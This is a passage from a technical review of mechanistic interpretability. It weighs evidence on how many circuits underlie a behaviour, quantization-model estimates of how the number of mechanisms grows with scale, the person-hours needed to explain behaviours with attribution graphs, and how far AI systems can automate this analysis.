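| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both tasks about as well as each separate circuit does its own, so high faithfulness is not evidence of a single mechanism. The search had mostly joined the two separate circuits together, since 28% of the mixed circuit's connections were in both, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither.

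The same thing might happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant, to within the measured noise. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. These totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. In all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence, each circuit worked on the other variant.

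One-way transfer is hard to interpret because one circuit may contain the other, or the two may be different mechanisms that overlap. Measuring the overlap in connections doesn't help much, since its median was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues grouped the examples by which connections mattered most for each, then searched for a circuit in every group. For all seven pairs with no transfer, the groups largely separated the two variants. In five of the seven, the resulting circuits also differed in which variant they explained, although one difference was weak. Random groups produced such a difference in two. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping did not do consistently better than random groups. The researchers also had to set the number of groups to the number of variants, because the automatic method produced too many.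 The procedure can therefore suggest where a boundary lies, but it can't yet determine how many mechanisms there are.

Wu and colleagues found sharper differences by looking for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. The researchers argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because there are endless possible templates. Weight-sparse training did not clearly help, because templates shared more of their connections in sparser models but so did unrelated tasks.

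### Different circuits that do the same job

The evidence from Wu and colleagues is mostly about which connections the circuits contain. They give one example of an intervention, in which a circuit chosen to make plural verbs more likely in one sentence made singular verbs more likely in another. But Bayat Makou and colleagues show that low overlap between circuits can be very misleading by itself.

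The study used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. The logic is the same whether the words are rare or common. The study used five sets of prompts, one for each of four word-frequency bands and one with a natural mixture of frequencies. The circuit search tests connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. Running it three times on each set in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

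Most of the apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common words was ordinary variation between runs. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37 (the connections they share divided by all the connections in either), compared with only 0.39 for two circuits from the same band.

To test what the band-specific connections did, the researchers started from the core of connections found in all five conditions and added the ones found for a single band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the same four models, the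 output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the prompts came from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

To check whether their tests would have detected two real mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In all six, circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between runs, while the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different circuits that mostly transferred.

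This result doesn't overturn the evidence for several mechanisms per task. Word frequency is only one way to vary a prompt, and changing it doesn't change the required computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues also didn't test whether signals differed inside a shared component, which is where the two name orders differ in GPT-2. Unequal circuit size explains some of the one-way transfer in their study, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections needed for common words. It can't explain the 86 one-way pairs, because those circuits were all the same size.

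### Checks for a claim about the number of mechanisms

Any such claim should name its rule and its units, because GPT-2's two name orders can count as one, two or three mechanisms. If the claim is that a behaviour has many mechanisms, a reader should also ask for:

- Repeated searches on the same kind of prompt, so that the overlap between conditions has a baseline. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.
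- A test of each circuit on the other's prompts, keeping only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any selected component, which raised the accuracy of the shared core by 0.22 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and could make an incomplete circuit look adequate.
- A case with two known mechanisms that the same tests tell apart.
- For latents, matching results from other seeds and dictionary sizes, and interventions in which the supposedly separate latents have different effects.

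If the claim is that there is only one mechanism, the evidence should include:

- Faithfulness for each variant separately, including phrasings that played no part in the search.
- A comparison with circuits found on each variant alone, to see whether the single circuit is just their union.
- A search for subgroups of examples that does better than random groups and doesn't take the number of groups from the researchers' own labels.
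- The signals that shared components receive. In a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that IOI prompts in four languages used common components but partly language-specific signals, so a list of shared heads would have missed the difference.

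## Estimating how fast the number of mechanisms grows with capability

Nobody has counted the mechanisms in a large model, so estimates of how quickly the number grows rest on theory. Most start from scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as developers add parameters and data. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the smooth curve by supposing that a network learns many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. If this is right, we can work out from the loss curve how many more quanta a better model has learned.

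### The quantization model

The model makes three assumptions. A network either has learned a quantum or has not. It learns the most useful quanta first. And the frequencies with which predictions rely on the quanta follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most used quantum matters for a randomly chosen token with probability

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number, and $\zeta(1+\alpha)$ is the sum of $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ over all $k$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To keep things simple, suppose that each token relies on exactly one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

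$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with the area under the curve $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ beyond $n$, which is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. The excess loss above the floor $a$ is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Michaud later applied the same calculation to the latents of sparse dictionaries in the 2025 study of curved features.

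If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many quanta. If a network needs some fixed number of examples before it learns a quantum, the amount of data needed to learn $n$ quanta is proportional to $n^{1+\alpha}$.

For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. With $\alpha=0.08$, halving the excess loss takes $2^{1/0.08}=2^{12.5}$, or about 5,800, times as many quanta. A 10% cut takes 3.7 times as many, and a model with ten times as many quanta has only 17% less excess loss. If excess loss is a reasonable proxy for capability, small gains in capability would involve very large numbers of new mechanisms.

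### What this would mean for coverage

Suppose that researchers have explained the $m$ most used of a network's $n$ quanta. The share of use that stays unexplained is then about

$$\frac{m^{-\alpha}-n^{-\alpha}}{1-n^{-\alpha}}$$

The following figures are illustrations, because nobody knows $n$ for any real model. They assume a billion quanta and $\alpha=0.08$.

| Quanta explained | Share of all quanta | Share of use left unexplained |
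|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 48% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 million | 10% | 4.8% |
| 590 million | 59% | 1% |

(The formula uses areas in place of sums. Adding up the series itself gives 16% instead of 17%.)

Explaining 0.1% of the quanta would cover 83% of use but leave 999 million quanta unexplained. Cutting the unexplained share of use from 17% to 1% would mean explaining 590 times as many quanta, which would take 590 times as much work if each required the same effort. The rarest quanta would also be very hard to find by chance, since the billionth would matter only about once in 70 billion tokens.

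### Evidence from toy tasks and gradients

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data built to fit it. Their toy dataset had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha=0.4$. In each subtask, the network had to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Extra bits indicated which subtask to do. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally sooner for the more common subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as predicted, which shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth curve. But the researchers built the separate skills and the power law into the data, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary text has either.

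The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, as the theory predicts for a token that relies on a single quantum. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens rely on many quanta, but they concede that a smooth process with no discrete pieces might be the simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

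They also looked for the quanta directly. For a given token, the gradient gives the direction in which training would adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. If two tokens have similar gradients, the network may be using the same parts to predict both. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them by gradient. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing cases of continuing a numbered sequence.

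If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies, with a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope between the 100th and the 1,000th largest group was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but also with any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44. The grouping assumes one quantum per token, which the researchers think is probably unrealistic, and they got similar-looking curves from an artificial version of the procedure with a lot of noise. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups often don't correspond to skills a person could interpret. A sample of 10,000 tokens is also too small to show the tail, so any statement about the billionth quantum extrapolates the curve by a factor of a million in rank.

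### When individual tokens become predictable

A much larger study supports the idea that smooth curves hide sudden steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out over 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. They followed the loss on individual tokens in fixed texts and fitted an S-shaped curve to each:

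$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{after}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\big]$$

Here $t$ is training time, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss on token $i$ drops by $\Delta_i$ around time $\tau_i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets how abrupt the drop is. The drops had similar shapes, and their times roughly followed a power law, with many early drops and progressively fewer later. When Wang and colleagues added up one standard drop per token, each at its own time, the total closely matched the slope of the real loss curve. The loss on a given token tended to drop at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, which fits the assumption that networks learn things in a set order.

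Drops in the loss on individual tokens don't correspond one-to-one with mechanisms, though. A single new mechanism could lower the loss on thousands of tokens at once, and predicting one token may require several mechanisms. The fitting method also finds only the main drop for each token, so it can't rule out many small improvements around it.

Mechanisms can form without visibly affecting the loss. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and graph search. On six of them, the loss barely moved over a wide range of training compute and then fell quickly. Linear classifiers trained on the activations could often find intermediate results, such as the carry bit in addition, before the loss fell. These intermediate results affected performance. For example, erasing the carry bit from a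 network trained on 16-bit addition raised its loss from under a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction did almost nothing.

Many of these early features faded in networks trained with more compute. Naidu and colleagues didn't investigate why, but suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations. If so, mechanisms don't simply accumulate, contrary to what the quantization model assumes. The model also assumes that quanta are independent, which seems doubtful when one skill builds on another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites language-model checkpoints in which component tasks were learned before the composite ones. The order was looser in Naidu and colleagues' experiments, where some features appeared at the same time as others that depend on them.

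### Rival theories and other exponents

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how randomly linked points form clusters, to explain why natural data would consist of separate skills with power-law frequencies. The model treats all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions and links two neighbours whenever the same rule handles both. At a critical density of links, cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster can serve as a quantum. For data with six or more dimensions, the theory gives $\alpha=1$.

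Above the critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and there is no sequence of quanta to learn. A larger network then approximates one connected function more finely, as an older theory of scaling proposed, so the number of mechanisms wouldn't have to grow. Brill tested the theory only on toy data, and it isn't clear whether language is above or below the critical density. The predicted exponent of 1 is far from the 0.083 for Pythia, but Brill measures a model's size by its effective degrees of freedom and doesn't specify how these relate to parameters.

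Training can reach rare skills sooner than their frequency suggests. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long, because the network made rapid progress on it after it had finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect. They propose that skills compete for a limited capacity to update the network, and that common skills stop competing once learned.

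This affects when a particular rare skill is learned more than it affects the total number of skills learned. In the simplest version of the competition model, with no capacity wasted, the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time. In the quantization model, it grows as time to the power $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0.93 for $\alpha=0.08$. The delay before a skill is learned also depends on the training algorithm. In Liu and colleagues' simulations with plain gradient descent, the delay grew roughly in proportion to the skill's rarity.

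In 2026, the theory found a practical use in predicting loss when training data is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, repeating the text as often as was useful. They compared several formulas, including one that follows from the quantization model:

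$$L(N,U)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N}+\frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ is the number of distinct training tokens, and $A$, $B$ and $E$ are constants. The bracketed term is inversely proportional to the number of quanta learned. The formula's typical error was 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for the standard Chinchilla formula, which has one more constant to fit and adds a term for model size to a term for data. A revision called SoftQ, which also fits how sharply the limit switches from parameters to data, reduced the error to 0.0080.

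This is good evidence that extra data helps large models more than small ones. It's much weaker evidence for quanta, since any formula with a similar bottleneck might fit just as well. SoftQ also implies a different exponent, because its excess loss for very large models falls as $U^{-0.125}$, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.14.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed floor, which is the loss that no model can beat. The exponent for Pythia describes the mean loss, while the theory describes the excess over the floor. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats, the excess falls by 5% with a floor of zero but by 25% with a floor of 1.6. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Chinchilla-type fit that includes a floor, and its exponent for parameters is about 0.46. That fit doesn't match the quantization model very well, because the model would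 predict an exponent for data of 0.46/1.46, or about 0.32, and the quoted one is 0.51.

Putting each exponent into the two earlier calculations gives very different answers:

| Where the exponent comes from | $\alpha$ | Growth in quanta to halve excess loss | Use left unexplained by the top million of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia losses | 0.08 | 5,800 times | 17% |
| SoftQ | 0.14 | 130 times | 9% |
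| Gradient groups | 0.24 | 18 times | 3% |
| Fit quoted by Huang and colleagues | 0.46 | 4.5 times | 0.2% |
| Brill, at the threshold | 1 | 2 times | 0.0001% |

The factor of 5,800 is misleading when quoted without its exponent. Every row has a long tail of quanta because the model assumes one, but the tail's share of the network's ordinary work could be anywhere from a sixth to almost nothing.

### How common a concept has to be

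Frequency also seems to determine which concepts a sparse dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues checked lists of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to see which had their own latents in the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. A concept was about as likely as not to have one when its frequency in the training data was a little below one over the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working latents for an even chance of having its own.

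The London boroughs that had no latent in the largest dictionary presumably fall below this line, although the model could name them. It could also name tens of streets in many of the boroughs, and most streets must be rarer in text than their boroughs. A dictionary can represent a specific thing that has no latent of its own by combining several general latents, but someone who searched the dictionary for that thing wouldn't find it.

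If we treat quanta as concepts, the rule makes those in the tail look even harder to find. With $\alpha=0.08$, the millionth quantum matters about once in 40 million tokens, so finding it would take a dictionary with roughly 40 million working latents. Some of the extra latents would split common concepts into several latents each. Training on text where the rare concepts are common, as O'Neill and colleagues did with medicine, should therefore find them better than adding latents would.

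Huang and colleagues ran a newer test on the network itself. In their theory, a network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ most useful ones, where usefulness is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. A larger network therefore adds rare tasks and finer details of common tasks at the same time. The researchers also found a reason why small networks fail at rare tasks even with unlimited data. When they withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, small networks learned a little whenever it appeared, then lost it as common tasks overwrote it. Large networks kept what they had learned and built on it.

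The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and those models represented more of the tasks' features. This is some of the most direct evidence that larger language models contain more features, since the researchers designed the tasks and knew which features to look for. But it covers only those tasks and doesn't give the total number of features in a model.

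### Why the number might grow more slowly

A general algorithm can replace many memorised cases. Column addition, for example, could replace 10,000 stored answers for sums of two numbers below 100. If a larger network made that switch, its loss would improve while its number of mechanisms fell. Michaud and colleagues note that memorising sums becomes very inefficient for large numbers, and they leave open whether scaling changes what networks learn instead of adding to it. The fading features in Naidu and colleagues' experiments might reflect such a switch, but Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of one in Pythia's arithmetic.

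Networks can also reuse mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares circuits between languages, and it uses the same lookup for 6 + 9 in sums and in journal citations. A thousand mechanisms can form almost 500,000 pairs, so a network could gain many new abilities by combining mechanisms it already has. The quantization model does not account for this, because it adds up independent contributions. But even if reuse keeps the number of mechanisms down, researchers would still have to explain how they work together.

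*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) questions the related assumption that circuits spread over more components as models grow. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, counting how many attention heads he had to remove, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. Each head in Pythia computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine what it attends to and what it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

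| Model | Identifying the recipient (IOI) | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The facts are ones that all the models in a family knew. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper gives one removal in its table and eight in its text.)

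The attention design predicts these numbers much better than size does, and within Pythia there is no steady trend with size. But the two families also differ in their training data and methods, so the design may not be the cause. A low count also might not mean a simple mechanism. Removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disrupts six or seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and factual recall is in the first layer, where damage could spoil the input to every later layer. Removing it may therefore hurt performance on a task without revealing the circuit for that task. Removing a random head from the middle layers did no harm, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because much less of the network comes after a middle head.

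These results don't contradict the quantization model either. It predicts how many quanta a whole network has learned, and each quantum could be implemented by just one or two heads.

### Counts of units and counts of mechanisms

Researchers have counted several things that grow with model size. Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error in larger models, and larger Gemma 3 models needed more active neurons per token. Larger models also ended up with more features from the tasks Huang and colleagues invented. But latents and neurons aren't mechanisms, and estimating the number of mechanisms from these counts requires a rule for when two pieces of computation are the same.

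No one has shown by measurement that a leading model contains billions of mechanisms, that their frequencies keep following a power law beyond the first thousand or so, or that the loss curve and the mechanisms share the same exponent. These are inferences. The loss curve also covers only what a model learns from predicting text. Later training can teach a small model tasks it failed to learn that way, and a model that reasons in writing can solve harder problems with the mechanisms it already has. Capability can therefore rise without the growth in mechanisms that these formulas predict.

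One could test this directly by decomposing several sizes of one model family with the same method, counting the mechanisms by the same rule, and plotting the counts against excess loss. If the quantization model is right, the count should keep growing as a power law as excess loss falls. If general algorithms are replacing special cases, the count should level off or fall while the loss continues to improve.

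## The human labour needed to explain one behaviour

Estimating the total labour would require a count of mechanisms, which nobody has, and the time each takes to explain. Researchers seldom publish their hours, so any estimate of that time has to combine a few remarks with guesses. Before attribution graphs, researchers mostly worked by hand, and two well-known studies show how much work that involved.

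### Two analyses by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task, which is to complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked backwards from the output. They replaced each attention head's output with the one it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names, let the change reach only certain later components, and measured how much this reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the model's output. Then they looked for the heads that fed into the ones they had found.

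The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. In the full model, the correct name's output score was on average 3.56 higher than the incorrect name's. The circuit kept 87% of this lead when the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages and the MLP layers were left intact.

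A harder test was to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead. Removing all the name movers at once cut the lead by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

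The explanation leaves out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task without those after the first. It also doesn't explain why the heads that suppress "John" attend where they do. Because the circuit relies on spotting repeated names, Wang and colleagues guessed that a sentence repeating "Mary" would confuse the model. On such sentences, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, but they didn't fully understand what happened inside it. The five authors don't say how long the work took, though they mention skipping some checks for lack of time. The task was still in use four years later, when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied the roughly 20% of such prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong in that paper's test.

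In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model gets from the right answer to a multiple-choice question to the letter that labels it. A set of 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 whole MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total direct push towards the correct letter. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from one question to another, the model mostly switched to the first question's letter.

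The most interesting heads seemed to attend to the "nth item in a list". Three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough to choose the letter on ordinary questions. But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so "nth item" is at best part of what the heads compute. They did not study how Chinchilla determines the correct answer, which is the main thing a reader would want to know, and did only preliminary work on the earlier parts of the circuit. They also studied only six subjects, all ones on which the model did well. The paper has seven authors, one of whom did most of the experiments. It describes the manual work as "very labor intensive" but doesn't report the hours.

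### Hours per prompt with circuit tracing

With attribution graphs, much of the search happens before anyone picks a behaviour to study. In a March 2025 summary of its circuit-tracing work, Anthropic put the human effort at a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained analyst can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, although validation can take longer.

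These times apply when the method works. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this figure is hard to quantify precisely. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and they say even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose the prompts, so the rate for randomly chosen behaviours could be quite different. They found latents for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they couldn't tell whether Claude 3.5 Haiku hadn't planned the rhymes or the transcoder had failed to capture the plan.

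Where do the hours go? A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and someone has to make sense of them. *Circuit Tracing* describes the work:

- **Labelling.** Latents that respond to a particular word or promote one are easy. Those in the middle layers are more abstract, and an analyst may have to compare the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the latents they connect to. The researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable.
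- **Grouping.** In the acronym example, three latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all that matters is that the word starts with D. The researchers merged such latents into "supernodes" by hand, because no automatic method they tried covered all the groupings they needed.
- **Choosing contrast prompts.** To test whether Haiku goes through "Texas" on the way from Dallas to Austin, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt about Oakland, took its "California" latents and swapped them in. The answer changed to Sacramento. Each such test needs a second graph with its own labels.
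- **Validating.** Somebody has to choose a strength and a range of layers for every intervention.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives a sense of how much work it takes to explain a very small behaviour. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and other researchers had already described part of the mechanism. Goodfire picked 160 influential latents (counting duplicates) from this one prompt, then ran about 100 more prompts with different years to see what they did. It skipped the grouping step and published only a hand-picked selection. One latent mattered only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 6 and 14. Other latents presumably cover other ranges, and a graph for 1711 wouldn't show them.

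Counting explained prompts can overstate how much is understood, because an explanation of one prompt may not cover the whole behaviour. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. By the time of that review, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia, but generating a graph is easier than interpreting it.

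### What the dictionary costs

Training the transcoder is a fixed cost, paid once per model. *Circuit Tracing* estimates it for two of Google's open models:

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Compute (floating-point operations) | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

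Haiku's 30-million-latent transcoder was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute this took. Scaling the Gemma 2 9B figure by latents and tokens alone multiplies it by 32, to about 120,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $370,000. The true figures would be higher if Haiku has more or wider layers than Gemma.

This cost comes to $370 per explanation if spread over a thousand, and is negligible if spread over a million. Most outsiders don't pay it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular open models, and several groups have since shared trained transcoders.

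Building the method took more labour than explaining one behaviour with it, but that work doesn't have to be repeated for each behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors. If each spent half a year on it, which is only a guess, the total would be 13.5 person-years.

### An estimate to rerun

Let $t$ be the hours spent on each prompt, $s$ the share of prompts that give a satisfying explanation, and $v$ the extra hours of validation for each success. The hours per successful explanation are then

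$$H=\frac{t}{s}+v$$

To explain $N$ behaviours, each of which takes $k$ successfully traced prompts, people need $NkH/1600$ person-years, if a working year has 1,600 hours. The base case assumes:

- $t=3$, as a reading of "a few hours", with failures taking as long as successes.
- $s=1/4$, the rate that Lindsey and colleagues report.
- $v=4$, which is a guess, since they say only that validation can take more time.
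- $k=1$, which treats one traced prompt as an explanation of the behaviour. This is generous.

That gives $H = 12 + 4 = 16$ hours, or two working days. A thousand behaviours would take 10 person-years and a million would take 10,000. Each of the other rows changes one assumption, except the last, which drops the formula and assumes a research project like the early studies. The project's length is invented because neither study reports how long it took.

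| Assumption | Hours per behaviour | Person-years for 1,000 | Person-years for 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 16 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Analysts give up on failures after 1 hour | 10 | 6 | 6,250 |
| 1 prompt in 10 succeeds | 34 | 21 | 21,250 |
| Validation takes a 40-hour week | 52 | 33 | 32,500 |
| Each behaviour needs 10 prompts | 160 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Five people work for six months | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 million |

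The labour needed to explain one behaviour depends far more on what counts as an explanation than on anything else. A research project takes 250 times as much labour as a satisfying look at one prompt, and even the project on indirect objects left the MLP layers unexplained. The success rate, which people quote most often, affects the total much less. Cutting it from 1 in 4 to 1 in 10 only about doubles the hours.

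Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on this kind of research. 150 full-time researchers could finish a thousand base-case explanations in under a month and a million in 67 years. At the research-project standard, a thousand explanations would take them 17 years.

The formula also hides an assumption that I think is more serious than any of the numbers.

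It treats one behaviour as a substitute for another. Someone who wants explanations of any thousand behaviours can try about 4,000 prompts and keep the successes. Someone who needs to understand a particular thousand would get about 250 of them, and more hours of the same work wouldn't necessarily produce the rest. If error nodes block the important paths, or the answer depends on attention patterns, the analyst needs a better tool.

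### Whether later explanations get cheaper

Some of the work should carry over from one behaviour to the next. Researchers don't need to relabel uninteresting latents, such as "this is a math problem", for every graph, and some mechanisms recur in different tasks, like Haiku's lookup for 6 + 9. Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same components at work when they replaced exam questions with artificial ones that needed no factual knowledge. If labelling and grouping take half of the 16 hours, and four fifths of that work is reusable, the total falls to 9.6 hours.

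A familiar component can still play an unfamiliar role. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in their circuit, which were already known to continue repeated sequences. Here their output mainly signalled the position of the repeated name, and the team didn't work out how. One of Haiku's Texas latents responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with its role in the Dallas question. An analyst who reuses a label therefore still has to check it on the new prompt.

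An explanation of one model may not hold for the next. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to either name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. A new model also needs a new dictionary, and someone has to label its latents.

The behaviours still to be explained will probably be harder. Wang and colleagues picked a task with a simple algorithm that a person could state in advance, and most traced prompts are short. Rarer behaviours offer fewer examples to label from, and dictionaries are less likely to have latents for the concepts involved. Current models also reason in writing for thousands of words, and Anthropic says that tracing reasoning that long will require improving both the method and how people make sense of its results.

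Suppose the success rate is 1 in 4 for the first 1,000 behaviours, then halves for the next 9,000, again for the next 90,000, and again for the last 900,000. The hours per explanation would rise from 16 to 28, 52 and 100. Explaining all one million behaviours would take about 59,000 person-years, compared with 10,000 if the success rate stayed at 1 in 4. The last 900,000 would take 95% of the time.

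## How much of the analysis AI systems can take over

The estimate of 10,000 person-years for a million behaviours assumes people do nearly all the work. AI systems can now do much of it, sometimes for a few dollars per behaviour. But they are better at proposing explanations than at testing them, so the drop in cost has not brought an equal gain in reliability.

### Choosing a behaviour and finding its circuit

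Finding the circuit is the most automated step. The neuron-ranking method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* took a tenth as many backward passes as the older method in the same tests. It also works on unpaired sentences, so finding the circuit doesn't require writing a singular and a plural version of each one. The researchers still used pairs to test the result. People still have to judge whether the search has merged several mechanisms and work out why attention heads attend where they do.

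AI systems can also choose what to explain. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a pipeline called CHIVE that collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. A language model picks out unexpected behaviours, and an agent (a model that plans and runs its own experiments) then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often each behaviour still occurs. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. It shows which part of the prompt affects the behaviour, but not how the network processes that part.

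### Labelling features

To label a latent automatically, a language model reads texts on which the latent is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict which of $M$ new texts will activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the usual score as the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{score}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_m=y_m\big]$$

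Here $y_m$ is 1 if the latent really is active on text $m$ and 0 if it isn't, and $\hat y_m$ is the prediction.

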